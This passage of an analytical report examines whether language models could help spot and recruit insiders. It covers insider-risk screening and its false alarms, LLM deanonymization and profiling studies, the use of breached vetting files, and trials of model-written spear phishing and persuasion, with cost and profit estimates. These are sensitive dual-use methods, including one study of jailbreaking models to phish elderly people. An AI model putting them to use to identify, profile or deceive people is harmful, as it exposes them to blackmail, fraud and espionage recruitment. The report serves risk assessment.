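Vetting rules list problems separately. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), arrange them in a sequence that leads towards a hostile act such as espionage, sabotage or violence. They illustrate the model's four elements with cases including that of Benedict Arnold, the American general who defected to the British in 1780.

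| Element | What it covers | In Arnold's case |
|---|---|---|
| Personal predispositions | Psychiatric or personality problems, past rule-breaking, risky contacts | Frequent fights, smuggling, many relationships with British officials |
| Stressors | Personal, professional or financial pressure | War injuries, lawsuits, serious money trouble |
| Concerning behaviours | Visible problems during employment | Insubordination, an aggrieved letter to Congress, insulting members of a court martial |
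| Problematic organisational response | Inattention, poor investigation, or action that makes matters worse | George Washington did not know how disaffected he was |

In the model, risk grows as these factors accumulate, roughly in the order shown. Few employees show all of them, and good management can stop the progression. The fourth element makes the employer part of the explanation, which MICE does not. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' communications and attacked the company's computers several years later. He said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him.

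Shaw and Sellers also write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". This is hard to reconcile with the unremarkable spies described in *Understanding Espionage*. A model that searched only for troubled people would miss those spies.

The evidence for the critical path comes mostly from people who had already committed offences. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had problems with alcohol. In other research they cite, 78 per cent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before they contacted a foreign government.

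Like Herbig's figures on debt, these lack a comparison group. Suppose that 60 per cent of loyal staff also had a bad experience at work over a similar period. The experience would then be only 1.3 times as common among spies (78 ÷ 60). In a workforce with 10 future spies per million people, learning that someone had such an experience would raise the estimated chance that they will become a spy from 10 to about 13 in a million.

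Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that the ability to predict who will carry out a harmful act is "not well established". The model's developers have since begun comparing offenders with ordinary staff. Known offenders score higher on average, but their files may be fuller because somebody has already investigated them, which could raise their scores.

The model has nevertheless become popular. Shaw reports in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* that more than 2,000 practitioners have trained in it. An analyst can score a case in about 20 minutes with the shorter of two tools based on the model. Related software searches employees' messages for unusual levels of anger, blame and victimisation. Shaw reports that these traits distinguish employees who have shown signs of insider risk from those who are merely unhappy. But signs of risk fall short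 of espionage, and Shaw calls the model a "useful heuristic" rather than a definitive method.

Shaw and Sellers suggest that case officers could use the same score to choose whom to recruit. A high score might mean someone is open to an approach, or too unstable to be worth the risk. A test of recruitment ability would have to separate these judgements, because a model could find the most troubled person in an office and still have chosen a poor recruit.

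### Why screening produces so many false alarms

Even a good predictor would struggle, because spies are so rare. Suppose an employer has 1,000,000 staff, 10 of whom will become spies. A screen catches 80 per cent of the future spies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way for any screen:

True alarms = 10 × 0.80 = 8

False alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

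Share of alarms that are true = 8 ÷ 10,008 ≈ 0.08 per cent

The employer would have to investigate about 1,250 people for each spy it found, and would still miss two spies in total. A flagged person is about 80 times as likely as the average employee to become a spy, but that is nowhere near enough to justify accusing anyone. For half the people it flagged to be spies, the screen could wrongly flag only about 8 loyal people in the whole workforce. False alarms matter less to a recruiter, because one acceptance may be enough.

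A second screen with the same accuracy would reduce the flagged group to about 6 spies and 100 loyal employees if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. But if both screens treat debt as a warning sign, the second will flag many of the same loyal employees.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) makes the same argument about lie detectors. Its hypothetical example is a group of 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, who take a polygraph test more accurate than the research supports. If the test is set to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, and reducing that number to 39 means catching only 2 spies. The committee concluded that polygraph screening was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on, though it might deter some people or prompt confessions.

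The underlying research was also weak. The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of which tested people about specific incidents, usually mock crimes, rather than their general trustworthiness. The committee's chair said in a statement also titled *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002) that the committee had found no studies on testing alleged spies and no alternative that could reliably identify security threats. Doctors often deal with false alarms by giving a more accurate second test, but the polygraph had no such follow-up. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine several screening methods but found no serious research on doing so.

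### Automated vetting and AI

The US government has automated part of this work for more than a decade. *eAdjudication* (Baweja, Morse and colleagues, 2020) tested a system that uses fixed rules rather than a language model. The system approves an application if every answer and record check falls within a permitted range, and sends all other cases to a human. The rules are so cautious that an applicant who misremembers the month of their graduation fails the automated check.

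Baweja and colleagues compared the system's results with human decisions on 6,331 investigations for Secret-level clearances. Humans had approved all but one, so a program that approved everybody would have agreed with them more than 99.9 per cent of the time without detecting anything. The actual system sent a very large number of acceptable applicants to human reviewers. Loosening some of the rules cut these false alarms by about 9 per cent without increasing the number of people the system approved but humans had not.

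That second result is weaker than it sounds because the sample included only one unfavourable case, so the study could hardly measure how often the system would approve someone it shouldn't. Even that case was not a final refusal, because the applicant had yet to reply to the government's concerns. The study also treated human decisions as the correct answers, so the system would have been marked correct for agreeing with an adjudicator who approved a future spy.

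DCSA now wants AI to do more of the vetting. Mark Nehmer, one of its analytics and innovation chiefs, said that AI could cut parts of the process from "months to hours", according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026). AI would make many tiny decisions and pass the results to a human. Nehmer's figure covers only speed, and the agency would also need to know how often the AI leaves out something that would have changed the human's mind, since a reviewer who sees only a clean summary has little reason to look further.

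A language model might do better than fixed rules on credit reports, which cause more of the older system's false alarms than any other part of the file. It could detect, as Curry did, that a large debt followed a divorce and that the person has nearly paid it off. Developers could test that skill against thousands of past decisions, but they couldn't test the model's ability to identify future spies the same way, because a typical sample of cleared staff contains no known spies.

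## How much can models learn about a person from public or stolen data?

Security vetting starts with a form on which people describe their own debts, relatives and past mistakes. Outside recruiters rarely have that form, so they rely on what people have posted, what others have published about them and, sometimes, stolen data. Language models have become good at finding and organising this material, for about 15 cents to $4 per person. There is far less evidence that they can identify which facts would make someone recruitable.

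Building a profile involves four tasks, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Take an engineer at a defence company who complains about her job on an anonymous forum:

- *Linking* means working out that the forum account belongs to her.
- *Extracting* means collecting facts she has stated, such as her job title.
- *Inferring* means concluding something she hasn't stated, for example that she is getting divorced.
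- *Judging* means deciding which of these facts would matter to a recruiter.

### Linking accounts to people

Anonymous accounts are worth finding because people talk more openly under a false name. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a model could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. The researchers knew who these users were because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the names and links, then gave a web-searching model a summary of each person. The model correctly named 226 of them (67 per cent), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for the rest. People who try to stay anonymous would probably be harder to identify.

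A recruiter who already has an employee's name must instead find that person's anonymous account. Lermen and colleagues tried this with 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system summarised each profile, shortlisted similar accounts, chose the best match and discarded doubtful matches. When the researchers set the cut-off so that 99 per cent of the remaining matches were right, the system found the correct account for 45 per cent of people, compared with 0.1 per cent for a method that predates language models.

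Every person in that test had an account to find, but many employees have none. The precision of the system, meaning the share of its matches that are right, depends on how many people have one:

Precision = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + p × w + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of people who have an account in the pool. The system matches a share c of them to the right account and a share w to a wrong one. It also assigns somebody else's account to a share f of the people who have none. Suppose c is 50 per cent, w is 5 per cent and f is 1 per cent. Precision is then about 91 per cent if everyone has an account in the pool, but only about 32 per cent if 1 person in 100 does.

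An attacker can respond by keeping only the most confident matches. From a separate test on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find about 9 per cent of the true matches, and 90 per cent of the matches it kept would be correct. To achieve this, the system could make no more than about one false match per million users without a second account. The test included only about 5,000 such users, too few to establish an error rate that low.

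In a larger comparison, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether 15 set-ups of different models could identify real people from interviews about using AI at work. A model wrote the 822 interviews, each containing details from the web pages of a real person who had discussed their own career on Reddit. The best five set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of cases. Once the right name appeared in the search results, the models gave it 91 per cent of the time, so the hard part was finding the right page.

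The models' stated confidence also indicated which names were likely to be right. In the six strongest set-ups that could search the web, only 18 to 45 per cent of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of the high-confidence ones. An attacker could therefore avoid most of the wrong answers, without checking them, by keeping only the high-confidence names. Two of the best five set-ups used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

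How often a model can identify people from anonymised interviews depends heavily on whom the researchers choose. The AI company Anthropic published 1,250 such interviews with professionals. Lermen and colleagues picked 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and believe they identified nine. Wen and Li searched the whole collection with a different model and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. Scientists publish papers under their own names, which a search can find. A payroll clerk usually has less public information online, but may still have access that a criminal wants.

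Wen and Li also found that refusals can hide a capability. In a sample of 143 interviews, an instruction to protect privacy cut average accuracy from 75 to 22 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the cases where the model withheld a name, its searches had already found the right one.

### Extracting stated facts

*Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) is the study closest to a recruiter's use of profiles. Its participants were 14 cybersecurity professionals from the researchers' own network, all with public Facebook and LinkedIn pages. The system collected their public information, extracted facts from it, inferred others, and merged everything into one profile per person. It then predicted how each person would respond to different kinds of approach. The participants checked the results against what they knew about themselves.

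The system extracted 711 facts correctly, got 15 wrong and missed 25. The usual summary of such results is the F1 score, which penalises wrong and missed items equally:

F1 = (2 × 711) ÷ (2 × 711 + 15 + 25) ≈ 97.3 per cent

A program that searched for fixed text patterns scored 28.0 per cent on the same pages, and a standard tool for recognising names, places and dates scored 17.3 per cent. Both are weak baselines because neither can match employers to job titles. A person copying the entries from a LinkedIn page by hand would do much better.

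The recall of 97.3 per cent, the share of all the facts that the system found, may be slightly too high. Casoria and Romano relied on participants to report missing items, so an item that the system missed and the participant forgot would not count as missing. The true recall is therefore probably lower, although they describe their figure as a lower bound because people may forget what they have made public. The system did worst on the person with the most data, whose profile accounted for 20 of the 25 missed items.

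Long histories of casual posts are messier than a LinkedIn page. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called AutoProfiler on 250 Reddit users who had each written about 857 posts and comments. The system produced an average of 86 facts and inferences per user, after the researchers discarded those with the lowest confidence scores. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 items and agreed with every one that the system had scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. However, they did not know who the users were, so if someone had lied about being a nurse, "nurse" would probably have counted as correct.

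### Inferring what people haven't said

Research on this task with language models began with *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). In one example, a commenter describes getting stuck at a junction while waiting to make a "hook turn". The comment doesn't name a city, but GPT-4 inferred Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer eight attributes. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5 per cent of its first guesses correct.

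The model correctly identified sex 98 per cent of the time, place of birth 93 per cent, relationship status 92 per cent, current location 86 per cent and occupation 72 per cent. Accuracy was lowest for income, at 63 per cent, a figure based on just 40 cases. After a commercial anonymising tool removed explicit references to places, accuracy on location was still about 55 per cent.

The researchers in this study decided the correct answers themselves by reading the same comments as GPT-4, with extra help from search engines and the names of the forums. They left out labels they were unsure of. The 85.5 per cent therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers on cases those readers found reasonably clear, not how often it was right about the person.

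Casoria and Romano avoided that problem by asking the people themselves. Participants each rated 18 inferences, including their main skills, interests, career direction and access within their organisation, and suggested topics of conversation. The average rating was 4.73 out of 5.

But people readily agree with general descriptions of themselves. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students identical personality sketches and told them that each sketch was individual. On average, the students rated the accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Some of the inferences in the Naples study are more specific than Forer's sketch, but others needed little evidence. Participants rated the system's description of their technical sophistication at 4.86 and its description of their security awareness at 4.79. Since all 14 worked in cybersecurity, a guess based on job title alone might have scored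 nearly as well.

The system's own confidence in its inferences averaged 4.05 out of 5, well below the participants' ratings. Casoria and Romano conclude that it was underconfident. The participants may also have rated the inferences too generously. A simple control would have been to show each participant their own profile and a colleague's, without saying which was which. If the colleague's profile had also scored above 4, most of the apparent accuracy would have come from statements that fit anyone in the profession.

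### Personality, distress and money trouble

Models are much worse at inferring personality than at inferring where someone lives. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on interviews with 555 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. Many had been through stressful events such as illness or trouble at work. The participants also completed a ten-question personality test, and the models predicted their answers from the interview transcripts.

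The best correlation between a prediction and a participant's own answer was 0.27, for the statement "tends to be lazy", which means the prediction accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation between people. Some correlations were negative. A ten-question test is a rough measure of personality, which limits how well any prediction can do, and the models were fairly small. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites somewhat better results from earlier work, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 for traits inferred from Facebook posts and about 0.25 to 0.40 for those inferred from other writing.

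When Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with a similar model, it gave nearly the same personality scores each time. But the model was mostly repeating the same errors, so running it again is a poor way to check a profile.

Distress and money trouble matter more to a recruiter than personality, given how many of the spies Herbig studied were in debt. None of these studies measures how well a model can recognise debt from someone's posts. The nearest attribute in Staab and colleagues' work is income, which is a poor substitute because people with high incomes can also fall behind on their debts, as the cybersecurity specialist in one of the clearance cases did.

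Evidence on distress is also thin. AutoProfiler extracted health conditions and relationship details from Reddit posts, but a recruiter would also need to know that a person's trouble is current. Du and colleagues did not test whether AutoProfiler could recognise a crisis as it happened. Casoria and Romano mention an earlier system that combined people's accounts on several networks to detect suicidal thoughts, but it used methods older than language models.

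### Judging what matters to a recruiter

Casoria and Romano tested judgement with 12 questions, four each about career, communication and interests. Each question offered four options drawn from the participant's profile. Participants ranked the options by preference, and the system tried to predict the order.

The researchers scored each prediction with Kendall's tau. Four options form six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by six. If one pair is out of order:

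τ = (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67

A perfect prediction scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and random guesses average 0. The system averaged 0.36, so it put about 68 per cent of pairs in the right order, against 50 per cent by chance. It predicted the participant's first choice 52 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, and the whole order 15 per cent of the time, against about 4 per cent.

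The average was above zero for all 14 people, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. But beating random guesses doesn't show that the personal information helped. For example, if one question is about the tone of a message and most people prefer a polite tone to a pushy one, a model could predict their answers without seeing their profiles.

The results by topic fit this explanation fairly well. The system did best on communication (0.54), where many people may share the same preferences, followed by career (0.30) and interests (0.23), where knowing the individual should help most. Casoria and Romano instead explain the pattern by saying that a person's writing style is consistent across posts, while evidence of their interests is scattered. Both explanations could be true. The researchers could have tried to distinguish them by asking the system to predict each person's choices from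 another participant's profile.

Nobody in the study received a real approach. The participants knew they were taking part in research, and ranking the four messages had no consequences for them. Someone could rank a message about a conference first and still ignore all four if a stranger sent them. The participants did think that profiles like theirs would be useful for manipulation, rating that potential 4.3 out of 5. This is an opinion, though a better informed one than most because they work in security.

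The profiles also left out most of what the espionage cases suggest a recruiter would want. The system had no category for debt, resentment of an employer or divided loyalties, which may rarely appear on public LinkedIn and Facebook pages, where people tend to present themselves well. Inferring a person's access within an organisation does help with spotting, and their interests and career hopes could suggest a reason to make contact, much as Tai Shen Kuo used Gregg Bergersen's hopes for a consulting job.

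*An LLM Agent-Based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (Miyamoto, Iimura and Michishita, 2026) focuses more on what makes information dangerous. It presents a system designed to protect senior staff at Japanese universities from fraudulent emails. The system builds a "vulnerability profile" from public sources, including a professor's authority over research funds, regular collaborators and yearly deadlines, and uses it to work out which fraudulent messages would seem plausible.

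The deadlines are a useful addition because they show when a person might be in a hurry. However, Miyamoto and colleagues chose the categories themselves, so the model only had to fill them in. Their system also looks for ways to deceive someone who means no harm. That covers unwitting recruitment, but a person who would click on a false grant notice wouldn't necessarily agree to sell secrets.

### What breached data adds

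In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handled most federal background checks, announced that hackers had stolen the investigation records of 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million had applied for a background check, and most of the others were applicants' spouses or partners. American officials blamed China. The records included security clearance application forms, which ask about relatives abroad, debts, arrests, drug use and some psychological treatment. Some records also contained notes from investigators' interviews.

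A thief with the completed forms would have little need for the techniques described so far. The forms contain names and Social Security numbers, so linking is easy, and applicants have already stated facts that a model would otherwise have to infer. They also cover people who never post anything online. The remaining work would mostly be judgement, the task for which there is the least evidence.

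Files like these have two weaknesses as a source of leverage. First, the applicant already disclosed the facts to the government, so a threat to tell the employer about an old arrest would have little effect. A blackmailer could still threaten to tell a spouse who didn't know, and a recruiter could still offer help with a debt or a sick relative abroad. Second, the newest OPM files are now more than a decade old, and many of the debts and marriages in them have ended. A model could compare old files with recent public information to see which problems are likely to persist.

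None of the studies discussed here gave a model stolen personnel, bank or medical files. Staab and colleagues note that an attacker could use illegally obtained chat logs, but they tested only public comments. Casoria and Romano list breach databases as a source to add in future.

The closest test is *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which used search histories that the internet company AOL published in 2006 with users' names removed. The researchers chose 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and gave them to a model that could search the web. In 10 cases, the model named a specific person and the researchers could support the match with public evidence. This 10 out of 40 is not a general success rate, because the researchers picked unusually revealing histories and had no official list of names to check the matches against.

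Even so, search histories are closer to what a recruiter would want than anything on LinkedIn, because they can include things few people would post in public. Ko and colleagues point out that identifying the owner of a search history also links that person to their searches about illness, lawsuits, money problems and family crises.

Ko and colleagues also tested models on structured records, which more closely resemble a stolen database. In one experiment, they gave a model two of a person's film ratings, with small errors added, and asked it to find that person among 1,000 Netflix customers. GPT-5 succeeded 79 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 about 53 per cent. A purpose-built program from before language models succeeded 56 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on its settings. Someone who stole a database could therefore match its records long before these models existed. The main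 change is that they no longer need a specialist to write the program.

In another experiment, the researchers created pairs of synthetic tables, such as purchase records and anonymous product reviews, with exactly one person in both. When asked for ordinary business analysis, Claude 4.5 still identified that person in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the type of data, and GPT-5 did so in 0 to 25 per cent. When asked to find the overlap, both models succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time. The types of record were realistic, but each table had only ten rows and no two people who were nearly alike. A stolen file on millions of people would have many near-matches, as well as misspelled names and outdated addresses.

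Results on other records are mixed. Lermen and colleagues cite research in which medical records still revealed sensitive information after commercial software had removed the identifying details. They also cite a study of anonymised court rulings in which even the best models struggled to identify the people involved. A model that does well on Reddit posts could therefore do much worse on official documents, and would need to be tested on them separately.

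### What a profile costs

Each profile cost Casoria and Romano $0.14 to $0.18 in model fees, about $0.16 on average, and took eight and a half minutes. At the average price, profiling an organisation's 10,000 employees would cost about $1,600. The web-searching system of Lermen and colleagues cost more, at $1 to $4 per person or $10,000 to $40,000 for the same workforce, because identifying an anonymous user takes more work than reading two known pages.

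Two studies also estimated that models were cheaper and faster than people. Staab and colleagues estimated that models inferred attributes at a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and 240 times as fast. Du and colleagues estimated that AutoProfiler cost a fiftieth as much as human profilers and worked more than 120 times as fast. All these figures exclude the work of building the system, and the fees for the first two systems also exclude the time needed to check the results.

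Much of a recruiter's work comes after profiling. If a system picked out 1 per cent of those 10,000 employees as promising, and a case officer spent only 10 hours getting to know each one, that would take 1,000 hours. Kuo spent years cultivating James Fondren. Automated profiling lets a recruiter consider far more people, but winning someone over would still take about as long unless a model can do part of that work too.

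## Do messages written by models get people to act, and does personal information help?

A profile is of little use to a recruiter unless it leads to a message that someone responds to. Emails written by language models do get people to click links, and short conversations with models shift people's political opinions. Details about a person's work seem to make phishing emails somewhat more effective, but personal information has made political arguments little more persuasive. Almost all of these findings involve actions that require very little effort or sacrifice, so they are much better evidence of whether a model can start a conversation than of whether it can recruit an insider.

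### A phishing trial with 101 volunteers

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to open a link, enter a password or send money. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to its recipient. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could do the whole job, from researching a person to sending the email. The researchers recruited 101 volunteers around universities. The volunteers stated their affiliation and field of work and expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers didn't mention phishing or say that they would track clicks.

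The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to one of four groups. In the control group, which received an ordinary spam message edited to get past spam filters, 12 per cent clicked the link. Emails written by human experts got 54 per cent to click, as did emails that models researched and wrote without help. When humans could correct the models' work, the rate was 56 per cent. GPT-4o did the research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. Both models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

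The researchers judged 88 per cent of the automated profiles to be accurate and detailed enough. Another 8 per cent were about the right person but contained little useful information, and 4 per cent described somebody else. The volunteers had made the profiling easier by stating where they worked or studied.

The tie between the models and the experts is weaker evidence than it looks. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 71 per cent. The experts also put less effort into each recipient than the comparison suggests. They wrote a single email for their whole group, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The email offered a place on a research project broad enough to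 interest people in many fields. A formatting mistake changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. About 8 of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with about 5 of the other 13.

The trial can't show how much the personal details helped, because the automated emails also differed from the spam in topic, quality and supposed sender. One well-chosen offer that took little research did just as well, so a plausible opportunity may be enough in a narrow group such as university researchers. The volunteers' explanations do give some evidence that personalisation helped. About 40 per cent of the responses from people who got the automated emails mentioned personal details as a reason for trust, compared with about 20 per cent in the expert group.

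### What automation saved

Heiding and colleagues also found that researching a person and writing a tailored email by hand took them about 34 minutes. Checking and correcting an automated email took under 3 minutes, and the fully automated process cost about 4 cents per email in model fees.

They then estimated an attacker's profit, which can be written as:

Profit per hour = n × (p × q × m − c) − w

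Here n is the number of emails sent per hour, p is the chance of a click, q is the chance that a click leads to a payment, m is the size of the payment, c is the cost of each email and w is the wage the attacker could earn elsewhere. For the automated emails, using the middle estimate of q and the average global wage:

60 × (0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 − $0.05) − $2.25 ≈ $98

The same calculation for the human experts gives about $1.20 an hour. Nearly all of the difference comes from n, because the calculation includes only two emails an hour for the experts. This assumption is harsh, since in the trial the experts sent the same email to everyone in their group.

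The least certain number is q, the conversion rate. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate for phishing, so they used one from legitimate online marketing, where the median is 2.35 per cent. With the lowest industry figure, 0.6 per cent, and an American wage, even the automated attacker loses about $11 an hour. The model also leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, which makes it a poor guide to the cost of recruiting someone. Heiding and colleagues exclude espionage because its payoff is not financial.

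### Trials on employees and older people

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university. The trial was part of the university's security training, and staff had received a general warning beforehand. Starting only from email addresses, the researchers found public information about 4,010 people. They used models small enough to run on their own hardware to turn this information into profiles and then into emails, for about 3 cents each.

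Of the 3,310 employees sent one of these personalised emails, 10.0 per cent clicked. The click rate for generic emails was 3.7 per cent when a model wrote them and 4.1 per cent when a human did. The researchers conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who were less likely to click. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison. The rates below are percentages of delivered emails.

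| Public information about the employee | Personalised, by models | Generic, by a model | Generic, by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A medium amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Among people with public information available, the personalised emails had a click rate of about 10.4 per cent. The generic ones averaged about 6.8 per cent if a model wrote them and 4.9 per cent if a human did. The click rate for personalised emails was thus about 1.5 to 2 times as high, but this is a rough estimate because only about 300 of these people were sent each generic email. Some of the gain could also come from more attractive topics, since the personalised emails were mostly conference invitations, requests to collaborate and similar university business, while the generic ones were a staff survey and a password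 warning.

Collecting more facts did not help these models, as the employees with the richest profiles were the least likely to click on a personalised email. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles so heavily that the personal details got lost. Their measurements support this only weakly, because the typical email reused 17 per cent of the words in a rich profile and 18 per cent of those in a shorter one, while the click rate halved. Another possible explanation is that people with a lot of public information are senior staff who receive many invitations and ignore most of them.

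A human still did clearly better than the models with the same material. A senior security researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 randomly chosen employees, using the same kinds of public information and the same supposed senders as the models, and about 24 per cent of the employees clicked. This is a fairer test of human skill than the shared template in Heiding's trial. But the models were small, and nobody has repeated the comparison with a current leading one.

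*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the trial, plausibly argues that the real danger is greater than the results suggest because the staff had been trained and warned. The university let the emails bypass its spam filter, which could have inflated the results, but the filter caught only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it separately.

Older people clicked less often in a smaller trial. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 emails written by models to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people clicked, or 11 per cent of the volunteers but only about 4.5 per cent of the emails. The paper describes these people as "compromised", although they only opened a link. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days,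 which may have made them more careful. Eight of the 12 clicks came from Meta's models, but 12 clicks are too few to rank the models reliably.

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested about 9,000 staff at an American university with emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation. It recorded who entered their login details after clicking, which is a more serious mistake than clicking alone. Emails written by models worked about as well as those written by communications professionals. Student workers were the most likely to click and to enter details. In a questionnaire, 34 people who had entered details gave the sender's identity, the message's relevance and its urgency as their main reasons.

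Across these trials, the click rate for emails written by models ranged from about 4 to 54 per cent. The trials differed as much in their recipients, and in what those recipients had been led to expect, as in the emails themselves, so no single figure represents the success rate of AI phishing. Comparisons within each trial are more useful to a recruiter.

### Changing opinions in conversation

Persuasion experiments try to change people's minds without tricking them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans argued an assigned side in ten-minute online debates against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and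 after the debate.

GPT-4 with personal data did best. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than in debates between two humans without such data. The paper also expresses this as the model being more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time, leaving out ties:

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) ≈ 64.4 per cent

The 81.2 per cent figure combines the model's general skill with its access to personal data, so it does not measure the benefit of personalisation alone. Measuring that benefit requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The original paper reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but the calculation was wrong. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) reports that personal data raises the odds by 48.7 per cent, with a confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent (P = 0.07), so the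 effect could be large or absent.

The best estimate of how much conversations with models change people's opinions comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about a political issue and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. When the models had no personal data about the participants, the conversations moved opinions by an average of 8.5 points compared with no persuasive conversation. The researchers also measured what made the models more persuasive.

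| Change to the model | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving it personal information | 0.43 |
| Training it with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling it to offer facts and evidence, compared with just telling it to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick its most persuasive reply from at least 12 (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

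Personal information made the models more persuasive, but it added only about 5 per cent to the effect (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64 points). Training after the initial stage and the instructions developers gave a model mattered much more. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims in a conversation, but the methods that increased persuasion also made those claims less accurate.

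This may not carry over to recruitment. A model can give a voter dozens of unfamiliar facts about housing policy, but an employee considering whether to sell secrets already knows most of what matters, including the likely prison sentence.

### Ten-cent donations

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured real donations, though very small ones. In two experiments with about 650 Americans each, participants read six short appeals from cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the appeals and humans wrote the rest.

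The model's appeals raised more than the human writers' did in both experiments. In the first, where the human writers had academic training in behavioural science, the model's appeals received an average of 14.2 per cent of the bonus and the humans' received 12.7 per cent. In the second, where ordinary Americans competed for a $10 prize by writing for people like themselves, the averages were 13.3 and 10.5 per cent. The larger gap is worth less than a third of a cent.

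Some appeals targeted the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, they raised no more than generic appeals. In the second, they raised 13.7 per cent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 per cent for generic appeals. Caffier and colleagues also tested appeals written for someone unlike the reader. These never did better than generic appeals, and readers found the model-written ones clearly less persuasive.

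How persuasive people found an appeal was a poor guide to how much they gave, with a correlation of 0.34 in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. In the second experiment, participants rated the model's personalised and generic appeals almost identically (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), so a study that collected only ratings would have found no benefit from personalisation.

### Why the studies disagree about personal information

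*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) found that GPT-4's political messages persuaded people, but that tailoring them to readers' personal attributes made no detectable difference. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that the best argument for a policy may be the same for everyone, or that GPT-4 had a poor idea of what particular groups believe. Critics warned against concluding that personalisation doesn't work. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed, and said that an effect might well appear with better models or other methods.

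Pooling the research hasn't settled whether personal information helps. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly personalised its messages.

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers calculate and describe the effect. A percentage increase in odds sounds larger than a change in percentage points. If half of the participants would otherwise end a debate above some level of agreement, raising the odds by 48.7 per cent would bring that share to about 60 per cent. The choice of comparison matters even more, as the correction to Salvi's paper shows. When both teams compare the same model with and without personal information, their results are compatible, because Salvi's wide confidence interval includes a very small effect.

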